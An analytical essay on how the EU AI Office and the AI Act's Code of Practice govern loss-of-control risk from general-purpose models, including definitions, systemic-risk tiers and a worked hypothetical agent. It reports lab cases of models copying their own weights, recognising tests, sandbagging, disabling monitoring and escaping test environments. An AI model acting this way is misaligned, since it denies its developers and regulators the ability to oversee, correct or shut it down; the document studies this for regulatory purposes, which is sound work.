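# The EU AI Office as regulator of loss-of-control risk

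## What loss of control means and what it takes for a regulator to own it

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, that supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, can perform many different tasks, and other firms can build them into a wide range of products. The EU's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on the developers ("providers" in the Act) of the most capable models, because harm from one such model could spread across the whole European market. The Act calls this danger systemic risk. The Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the press release that announced the change, lists loss of control among the risks.

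### Loss of control, misalignment and misuse

Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. Nearly all of this wording comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that developers may follow to show that they comply with the Act. For example, a model might copy itself onto computers its developer does not run, and the copy would carry on after the developer switched off the original. As of February 2026, the evidence for anything like this came from laboratories. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied files that the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. According to the report, models at the time could not reliably manage other steps that self-copying would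 need, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers.

Bengio and his co-writers, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, define loss of control more strictly than the Code does. In their definition, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. They exclude misbehavior by present-day chatbots and what they call passive loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that their control weakens even though no system evades it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) deliberately adopts the strict definition, on the ground that catastrophic cases call for a different kind of response and a different urgency.

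The strict definition may suit emergency planners, but it serves a regulator badly. Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) escapes a test environment, attacks another company's servers, and operates outside anyone's control for some days before its developer contains it. Because the developer regained control and the harm was bearable, the episode falls short of the strict definition. It arguably counts under the Code's wording, since nobody could reliably direct the model during those days. Something roughly like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An authority that waited for the strict definition to apply would get its first case only when its orders could no longer help. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the report with the strict definition, also chaired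 one of the working groups behind the Code (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

Loss of control can also be treated as a matter of degree. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites earlier writers who complained that the field has no definition anyone can act on and proposed grading cases by severity and persistence. On that scale, a contained escape still counts as loss of control, but with low persistence. The paper also includes a warning against picturing loss of control as a machine taking charge, since people can lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

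Misalignment is different from loss of control, though writers often confuse the two. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio et al. describe an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten, hack and expose him. Nobody intended that output, but the developer could still alter the chatbot or turn it off, so this was misalignment without loss of control.

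Misalignment can come from ordinary faults in training and doesn't require a malicious AI. The same report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had drawn the wrong lesson from its training data. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct but no better at being correct, because the developers had rewarded an imperfect stand-in for what they wanted.

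Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but it is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: the system can undermine human control, it has a propensity to do so, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The propensity could come from misalignment, or from a person who builds or instructs a system to escape oversight, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be free.

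That last route overlaps with misuse, where a person directs the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the risks by which party has the bad intent. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker has it help him attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, in the paper's narrower usage, the system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, for instance by giving confident answers that survive human checking although it has the information that they are wrong. The paper uses "knowingly" very loosely, and the word need not imply any inner life. A third category, mistakes, covers harm the system did not foresee, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.

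A single case can involve both misalignment and misuse. Shah and his co-authors imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights. Solving one problem also doesn't solve the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that a future general AI that faithfully did what people wanted would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk.

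The distinction between misuse and misalignment determines what a regulator has to investigate. In a misuse case, the police can pursue the culprit, and the developer's part is to make the model hard to abuse. Misalignment may involve no culprit, so a regulator responsible for it has to examine the developer's own training, testing and safeguards. It therefore needs access to the company, and may need it even when no outsider has broken the law.

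Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Some think human extinction is plausible; others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, before the summer's incidents, Bengio et al. judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control in their strict sense.

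### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission created it through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February 2024. The decision places the Office in the directorate-general for communication networks, content and technology, one of the Commission's departments, where it works under the department's annual management plan and the Commission's internal processes. Its officials were to come from the department's existing staff, and its operating money from an existing EU funding programme. The Office lacks the separate legal personality and the director answerable to a board that an independent agency would normally have.

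The *EU AI Act*'s definitions, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 64*, describe the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and treat any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. So the Office investigates and does the preparatory work, but the Commission would decide whether to fine OpenAI or Google.

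Besides regulating, the Office must, under its founding decision, support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and help Europe's competitiveness. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff in six units. One unit is called AI Safety, and others deal with robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI for societal good. Other fields have come to regret having one body both promote and police an industry. The usual worry is that the regulator will go easy on domestic companies, but that worry is weaker here because the companies under the heaviest duties are mostly American.

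The duties and the powers arrived at different times.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2024 | The decision creating the AI Office takes effect |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with most rules to follow in stages |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules for general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce the model rules |

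For the year between the last two dates, developers had legal duties that the Office could not enforce. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the Office could engage with developers only informally before the later date and can compel them after it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law adopted in July 2026, belongs to a package that postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models.

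Together, these facts do not establish that the AI Office is the only regulator with an explicit remit over misaligned model behaviour. The Commission's press release gives the claim some support, since it mentions the risk of "AI acting outside human control" as well as loss of control. Christoph ranks the Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI, but that is a judgement about strength, and a weaker body elsewhere could hold the same remit. Article 88 stops national authorities in the EU from enforcing the model rules on their own account, although they may ask the Commission to act. It has no bearing on California, which has its own frontier AI law.

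### Five questions

To own a risk, a regulator needs more than a mention of it in a press release. If the harm comes, there should be no doubt whose job it was to prevent it, and that body should have had the means. Five questions test for this:

1. Does the regulator's mandate name the risk?
2. Do developers have binding duties about it?
3. Can the regulator see what happens?
4. Can it compel a change?
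5. Does its authority reach the place and moment where the risk arises?

Naming loss of control in a regulator's mandate matters because regulators can often reach new harms through old laws, but only by luck. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which applied because the images appeared on one. When a model tampers with its own test environment, there is no post to take down, and an authority without this risk in its mandate would first have to argue that it had jurisdiction.

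An authority that names a risk but has no duties to enforce can only advise. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has technical staff whom the EU might envy. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code's safety chapter, opens with a statement in which the experts who led the drafting acknowledge this, but observe that the UK institute "does not even have regulation to enforce". In the EU, the Act binds every provider it covers, while the Code is one voluntary way to comply with the Act. It therefore matters a good deal which of the two contains the words "loss of control", because a company that declines to sign the Code still has to obey the Act.

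Problems are harder for a regulator to see here than in most fields. The evidence lies in logs of a company's internal test runs, and the company itself may misread it. Bengio et al. found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The developer has to notice the behaviour, and the regulator then has to hear of it from the developer or find it independently. After the attack on Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

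A regulator of loss-of-control risk would need the power to order a developer to tighten a test environment, hold back a model or withdraw it while doing so still helps. The threat of a fine can make a company careful beforehand, and for most corporate wrongs that is enough. But penalties after the event are poorly suited to loss of control, because the worse the case, the less can be corrected afterwards.

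Reach may prove the most awkward of the five for the AI Office. Many of the Act's duties are tied to placing a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU in the course of business. Bengio et al. list three features of a model's surroundings that bear on loss of control: how critical the systems around it are, which resources and channels it can access, and what it is permitted to do. None of these depends on the model being on the EU market. A model being tested in San Francisco, with internet access and permission to run code, can have all the opportunity it needs to escape control before its developer offers it to customers in Europe.

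## The AI Act's rules on systemic risk

No article of the AI Act uses the words "loss of control", so any authority the AI Office has over the risk must come from a broader term, "systemic risk", which the Act defines in a single sentence. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, did not change that definition, the rules that decide which models carry systemic risk, or the list of what their providers must do. In the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, the European Parliament and Council changed only how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

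### The definition, tested on a misaligned model

Point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be a risk that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the firms that build on it to their customers.

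To see what each part does, imagine a coding agent that hundreds of European firms have built into their software. During training, it learned to switch off monitoring programs that slow it down. The agent is misaligned because nobody intended this behavior, and once the monitoring is off, its users can no longer reliably direct it.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Misalignment isn't specific to models with such capabilities. The agent in the coin experiment was misaligned but could do little harm. Loss of control fits this part of the definition better, because the definition concerns risks, and this risk depends on what the agent can do. A weak agent that tried to disable the monitoring programs would fail to find them or to shut them down.

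This standard changes as models improve, however. A model that was among the most advanced in 2025 may no longer be by 2027, but that will not make it any safer. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers on the law, acknowledges that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or scaffolding (the software and tools that surround a model).

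The condition about the EU market makes sense because the Act is market law. Article 1 gives its purpose as improving the internal market and promoting trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The coding agent easily meets the condition, since hundreds of firms depend on it. An agent with few customers could still meet it through foreseeable harm to safety or public security, even if the harm has not happened yet. A developer whose own tests had shown the agent disabling monitors would struggle to argue that the consequences were unforeseeable.

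Damage that occurs only outside the EU is a harder case for the Commission. If the agent took down a hospital network in Ohio and caused no harm in Europe, the Commission would have to argue that the same model could foreseeably do the same thing in the EU.

The wording about the value chain suits faults that spread with a product. The coding agent's fault passes to every firm that builds on it and to those firms' customers. The wording fits an escape less well, because a model that copies its weights to rented servers may have spread at scale, but no firm sold it or built on it, so it hasn't spread along a value chain. The Commission could reply that the definition requires only that a risk *can* spread this way, and that a model that tends to escape would bring that tendency to every product built on it. That reply works for a model that has customers or will soon have them, but it looks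 strained for a model that leaves the laboratory only by escaping.

The definition does not depend on why the harm occurs. The Commission therefore doesn't have to establish whether a person directed the agent, whether its training went wrong, or what the agent's motives were. This makes misaligned behaviour easier to regulate, since the cause may stay unclear long after the event.

### Which models the rules cover

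The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It therefore covers American and Chinese developers as well as European ones. The heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in that class if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. Otherwise, the Commission can decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises the Office.

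When the Commission itself designates a model, it applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size of the training data, the computing power used in training and the number of business users in the EU. They also include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access, which are better indicators of loss-of-control risk than size. A relatively small model with broad permissions and internet access could in principle be designated on those grounds.

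Because benchmarks are contestable, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Anyone can estimate this total from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes in training. A typical language model performs roughly six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

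Take Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the threshold. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would take about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, so the presumption would not apply, though the Commission could still designate it.

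The calculation does not include a model's behaviour, so two models of equal size get the same result even if one of them switches off monitoring programs. The threshold is therefore useless for finding misaligned models, but its purpose is to put developers under the duties before anyone has found anything wrong.

The number of operations is also a proxy that can become outdated. In *Recital 111*, which explains the threshold, the legislators called it an initial figure that should change as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. If better methods let a smaller training run produce a dangerous agent, the presumption will not cover that agent until the Commission acts.

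The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. A company that plans a run of 4 × 10^25 operations generally knows the total before the run begins, so the Commission should learn of the model well before release. The Commission's guidance page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, likewise says that providers must notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. If a company fails to notify it, the Commission may designate the model as posing systemic risk once it finds out.

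A provider can contest the classification, but the Act allows this only "exceptionally". With its notification, the provider may submit substantiated arguments that the model, though it meets the condition, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that do not meet it.

Evidence of good alignment would probably not be enough for a rebuttal. A company might show that its coding agent had followed instructions in every test, but it has to address systemic risk in general, and an agent that obediently wrote malware for its users would still present such a risk. A more promising rebuttal is that the model is not very capable for the computing power used to train it.

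If the Commission designated the model on the Annex XIII criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### The four duties

The provision that matters most to a developer is artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, part of the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to:

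1. evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and document that testing;
2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether these stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
3. track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures;
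4. ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The AI Office's remit over loss of control rests mostly on providers' duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The duty has no closed list of risks, so it covers any risk that meets the definition. It also covers the sources of those risks, which is useful because misalignment is often better described as a source of risk than as the risk itself. If a provider examined what its agent might do to monitoring programs but not what in the training had produced that behavior, its assessment would be incomplete.

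The mention of development seems to require care while the model is still in the laboratory. However, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in its guide *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

The remaining duties fit misaligned models unevenly. Adversarial testing can reveal bad behaviour, but a model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave well only during tests. The reporting duty concerns grave harms such as a death or serious damage to property, and the coding agent could switch off monitoring programs for months without causing either. The drafters of the cybersecurity duty seem to have had in mind outsiders who break in to steal a model's weights. A model that sent out its own weights would defeat the same protections from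 the inside, and a provider that had guarded only against outsiders would have trouble arguing that its protection was adequate.

Providers can use the Code of Practice as evidence of compliance until Europe's standards bodies produce a formal standard. Providers that follow neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The preamble to the Omnibus describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", since following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The Code's mention of loss of control may influence what companies do, but it can't add a duty to the Act.

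### Control in the recitals

The AI Act addresses control in Recital 110, one of the numbered paragraphs in which the legislators explain their reasons before setting out the articles. The recital first gives broad examples of systemic risk, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. It then lists risks to which "international approaches" have drawn attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" or training other models. It also includes a model's autonomy and access to tools among the factors that influence systemic risk.

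The recital's phrase "issues of control" is loose and could mean anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a model that nobody can shut down. But the recital mentions alignment next to the phrase and self-replication a few lines later, which leaves little doubt that the legislators had in mind both misalignment and the copying that would make control hard to regain.

According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amending law, recitals don't bind on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to an EU law, where the recitals appear, has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the law's provisions.

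Recital 110 can therefore help settle what an open-ended term like "systemic risk" covers. If a developer argued that the Act doesn't cover the danger of an agent nobody can direct, the Commission could cite the recital, and the developer would have a weak case. But the recital can't create a duty to test for self-replication. The Commission also couldn't fine a company for ignoring the recital, because any fine would have to rest on a breach of Article 55 or another binding rule.

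A recital cannot remove a condition that an article imposes. If the articles exclude models still in training, Recital 110 does not bring them back in, even though its statement that systemic risks can arise along a model's entire lifecycle sounds broad enough to cover them.

### Is the remit explicit or implied?

Those who call the Office's remit over loss of control explicit can point out that no article of the Act names a particular systemic risk. Recital 110 lists chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation alongside control and self-replication, so loss of control has the same legal standing as the better-known dangers. If a remit were explicit only over risks named in an article, the Office would have no explicit remit over biological weapons, and few people would accept that.

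The European Commission has also been consistent about loss of control. Its 2024 questions and answers gave "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models" as an example of systemic risk, and its August 2026 announcement of the start of enforcement used the words "loss of control."

The argument that the AI Office's remit over loss-of-control risk is only implied draws on a comparison with Article 14 of the Act. That article requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to let a human overseer interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The legislators could have written a similar human-control requirement for the most capable models, but they did not.

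The EU's legislators also had a chance to revisit the matter in the Omnibus of July 2026, which added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material but nothing about control. Its preamble mentions "unpredictable model behaviour", but as something that the rules for high-risk systems address. Recital 110 reports the concerns of "international approaches", which is weaker than a finding by the legislators themselves. The Commission has been consistent in its interpretation, but it is interpreting its own powers. The Court of Justice has the final say, and it has had little occasion to rule because the Commission could not enforce these rules before August 2026.

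On balance, the Act's articles imply that the Office has authority over loss-of-control risk, and a recital names the risk. That should be enough for a model on the European market. The comparison with biological weapons is persuasive, and a company that denied the Commission's authority over an uncontrollable product would probably lose. The point about the stop button still holds, because it concerns what developers must do, not whether the Office may act. No article requires the provider of a general-purpose model to be able to shut the model down, contain it during tests or prevent it from interfering with monitoring. The Office has to derive these requirements from a general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and a company can dispute each step.

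### Older models and national security

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Omnibus postponed a good deal, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's note, confirms that the amendments neither suspend nor defer the duties on general-purpose models. Llama 3.1 405B, at nearly four times the threshold, is one of these older models. Until August 2027, the Commission can enforce the duties against a model released in September 2025 but not against its predecessor from June, even if both switch off monitoring programs in the same way.

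For loss of control, this gap is smaller than it looks, because developers replace their leading models within months and the newest are usually the most capable. Updates complicate this, since companies often keep training a model after its release, which can change how it behaves. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that not every modification of a model creates a new one, but the passage deals with other firms that adapt a model. If the same principle applied to the original developer, an update released in 2026 might fall under the grace period for a model from early 2025, even though it behaved differently.

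The Act's exclusion for national security has no end date. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that companies or governments supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion narrow. The exclusion also applies to AI systems, meaning finished applications, and doesn't mention general-purpose models. A developer that sells the same model to the public and to an army therefore keeps its Article 55 duties for that model. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a model that a company built for one defence ministry and offered to nobody else, but the Act leaves national security to the member states, and the Commission would be unlikely to try to enforce the duties in that case.

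Military uses are among those where losing control of an AI agent could do the most damage, because the agent might have wide permissions and access to critical systems. If a military agent stopped responding to its operators, their government would have to deal with it. The AI Office could investigate only if the same model was also on the civilian market, and its investigation could cover only the model's civilian use.

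## Loss of control in the 2025 Code of Practice

The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the Act's articles, but it does appear in an appendix to the Code of Practice. Only one of the Code's three chapters, Safety and Security, deals with systemic risk; the others cover transparency and copyright. In that chapter, Samwald and colleagues use the term for the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They write that it may arise from misalignment with human intent or values, self-reasoning (a model's ability to reason about itself and its situation), self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in its goals, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI.

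### What the definition covers

The Code's definition lists direct, modify and shut down as alternatives, so a company that could still switch its agent off but could no longer get it to follow instructions would have lost control. "Reliably" is difficult to apply because the Code sets no numerical threshold for it. An agent that ignores one in ten thousand stop commands may be reliable enough to draft emails but not to run a power grid.

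Taken literally, the definition also covers publishing a model's weights, because the developer can't modify or shut down the copies people download. Few people would say that Mistral, a French developer, loses control in the relevant sense each time it does this. The drafters included a rule that, where there is doubt, signatories read the appendix in good faith and in light of the probability and severity of harm. A weak open model would therefore raise no concern, but a very capable one would be harder to excuse, since the developer really can't recall it.

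*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither the Code nor California's law defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight. For AI used inside a company, the paper defines it as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to internal code. Under the Code's wording, a developer that can shut down a coding agent in a second has kept control of the model, even if it cannot find or undo what the agent wrote into its systems last month. The Code addresses part of this problem elsewhere by requiring signatories to tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

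Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, complains more broadly that policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of what loss of control means. I don't think a wide definition is a defect in itself, since a regulator can apply it to cases that nobody foresaw, but a company can exploit the same vagueness to dispute a case.

For misaligned behaviour, the definition matters less than the lists of risk sources that signatories must consult when they identify risks. The drafters sorted these into capabilities, propensities and affordances, meaning what a model's surroundings allow it to do. The entries that bear most directly on control are these:

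| Capabilities | Propensities | Affordances and context |
|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | Misalignment with human intent | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems |
| Planning over long periods | Misalignment with human values | Level of human oversight |
| Self-reasoning, including recognising a test | Acting without reasonable regard to the law | Vulnerability to theft or leakage of the weights |
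| Evading human oversight | Resisting changes to its goals, or "power-seeking" | Weak infrastructure security |
| Replicating or improving itself, or modifying its own environment | "Colluding" with other AI models | Interactions with other AI models |
| Automating AI research | | Poor explainability |

The columns match the three conditions for loss of control in the report by Bengio et al., which are capability, propensity and opportunity. Misalignment with human intent is the first propensity listed, so the Code explicitly names misaligned behaviour, which the Act mentions only in a recital. The drafters put "power-seeking" and "colluding" in quotation marks, presumably so that readers would not take them as claims about a model's inner life.

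The Code treats misalignment only as a source of risk, and the specified risk is loss of control. A chatbot that threatens a user is misaligned by the Code's standards, but the chapter requires little of its developer unless the behaviour could lead to loss of control or some other large-scale harm.

### One of four specified risks

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers following the chapter must always assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For other dangers, a signatory lists possible risks, examines their nature and sources, and determines which are systemic, so a listed risk can be ruled out.

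Signatories to the Code have agreed to treat loss of control as a systemic risk from the start. They therefore can't leave it out of their assessments by arguing that an escaped model without customers might not meet the Act's condition about the value chain.

The status also limits how a signatory decides what is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must define systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of danger, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities. For other systemic risks, the signatory may choose another kind of criteria if tiers don't suit the risk.

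That rule suits biological weapons, where the main worry is whether a model can help someone build one. It suits loss of control less well, because a tier based on capabilities alone doesn't distinguish between two agents that are equally able to disable monitoring programs when only one tends to do it. However, the drafters had a reason to prefer capabilities. A model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks, but a model that recognises tests may behave well in them and badly elsewhere.

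### How the wording changed between drafts

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The first draft, from November 2024, already listed loss of control, which Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, summarised as the inability to control powerful autonomous models. Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that the same draft treated the automated use of AI for research and development as a separate type of risk.

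The second draft appeared on 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission's timeline. In it, the entry had become "loss of human oversight" and was listed alongside large-scale illegal discrimination, as MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* records. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March as the basis for a last round of comments. The final text of July 2025 restored "loss of control", removed discrimination from the compulsory list, and made automated AI research one of the sources of loss of control.

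Two of these changes widened the entry. The final definition applies to "a model", without the words "powerful" and "autonomous", so a signatory can't skip the assessment because its model has little autonomy. Replacing "oversight" with "control" is also an improvement, since a company might watch every step an agent takes and still be unable to stop it. The changes in wording may not all reflect deliberate policy, though. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came with a warning that the experts might not yet have worked on the passages they had left unchanged.

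The drafters justified their list by citing the "international approaches" in Recital 110. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, likewise argue that the Code builds on an existing consensus, including the G7's Hiroshima Process and the safety commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. On that view, the drafters wrote down what the leading companies had already largely accepted.

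Critics objected more to the Code as a whole than to its entry on loss of control. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reports that CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called the Code's burden disproportionate. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code went far beyond the Act.

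People who care most about present-day harms object more specifically that the drafters made the assessment of loss of control compulsory but left discrimination to each provider's judgement, even though a model that sorts job applicants by ethnicity does damage now. The best reply is that EU equality law, data protection law and the Act's own rules for high-risk systems already cover discrimination, while hardly anything else in EU law covers loss of control. That explains why a regulator might want loss of control on the compulsory list, but not why discrimination had to be removed from it.

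The drafters also weakened the protections for whistleblowers, which bear on control. Soder and Prović note that earlier drafts contained such protections, but the final text only refers to the EU's existing directive, which probably doesn't protect employees in the United States. Most of the people who read the companies' internal test logs work there.

### One model, from framework to report

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is developing a coding agent called Tern, the successor to the agent that switched off monitoring programs. All figures for Tern are invented.

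The company needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that sets out how it manages systemic risk. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days. For loss of control, the company defines three tiers:

1. Tern can disable a monitoring program if a person gives it step-by-step instructions.
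2. Tern can find and disable monitoring on a typical company network, without instructions, in at least half of its attempts.
3. Tern can do the same and keep the change hidden from a security team for a week.

The company chose the number of tiers, the test network, the one-half threshold and the one-week period, and these choices decide which tier Tern is in. If Tern succeeds in 40 per cent of its attempts, it stays in tier 1, but with a threshold of a quarter it would be in tier 2. The Code does not specify which threshold to use. It requires the company to make the tiers measurable, justify them, describe the safeguards that each tier would trigger, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. A tier defined as "Tern poses a serious risk" would not meet these requirements because nobody could measure it.

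The company then writes risk scenarios. In one, an update leaves Tern with a tendency to disable any monitoring that slows it down, and several hundred customers can no longer see what the agent is changing in their systems. The company decides how many scenarios to write and in how much detail, but it has to take account of incidents and near misses involving similar models. After the summer of 2026, it could hardly leave out a scenario in which an agent breaks out of a test environment.

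Testing starts during training. The company runs light, often automated checks at points it has chosen in advance, such as when it first gives Tern internet access. Before release, it must do a full assessment using state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Its testers should have the version of Tern with the fewest safeguards, and the drafters suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The testers must also reduce the chance of sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its ability in a test. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well.

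Say the testers tell Tern to disable the monitoring on 200 simulated networks, and it succeeds on 120. That puts it in tier 2. They also give it 200 ordinary tasks without mentioning monitoring, and it leaves the monitoring alone every time. This is reassuring, but less so than it sounds. If Tern's true rate of interference were *p* per task, the chance of seeing none in 200 tasks would be:

(1 − *p*)^200

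This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.015. So the testers can't rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, that Tern interferes in 1.5 per cent of tasks. If customers gave it 10,000 tasks a day, that would mean about 150 cases daily. The calculation also assumes that Tern behaves the same way in tests as in use.

The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty of this kind but lets the company decide how large it should be. The company must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, though a word such as "moderate" is enough.

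The company, not the AI Office, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has dealt with the problem. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the Commission as saying that duties over systemic risks, including loss of control, apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code's text is consistent with that, although it requires the full assessment only before release and when circumstances later change.

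Tern is in tier 2, so the company needs the safeguards it promised. It blocks Tern from any account that controls monitoring software, filters its commands, and releases it to 20 vetted customers first. The company could also train Tern on examples of the bad behaviour, but it would have to report the drawbacks. One drawback the drafters mention is that such training can make later cases harder to spot. After adding the safeguards, the company repeats the assessment.

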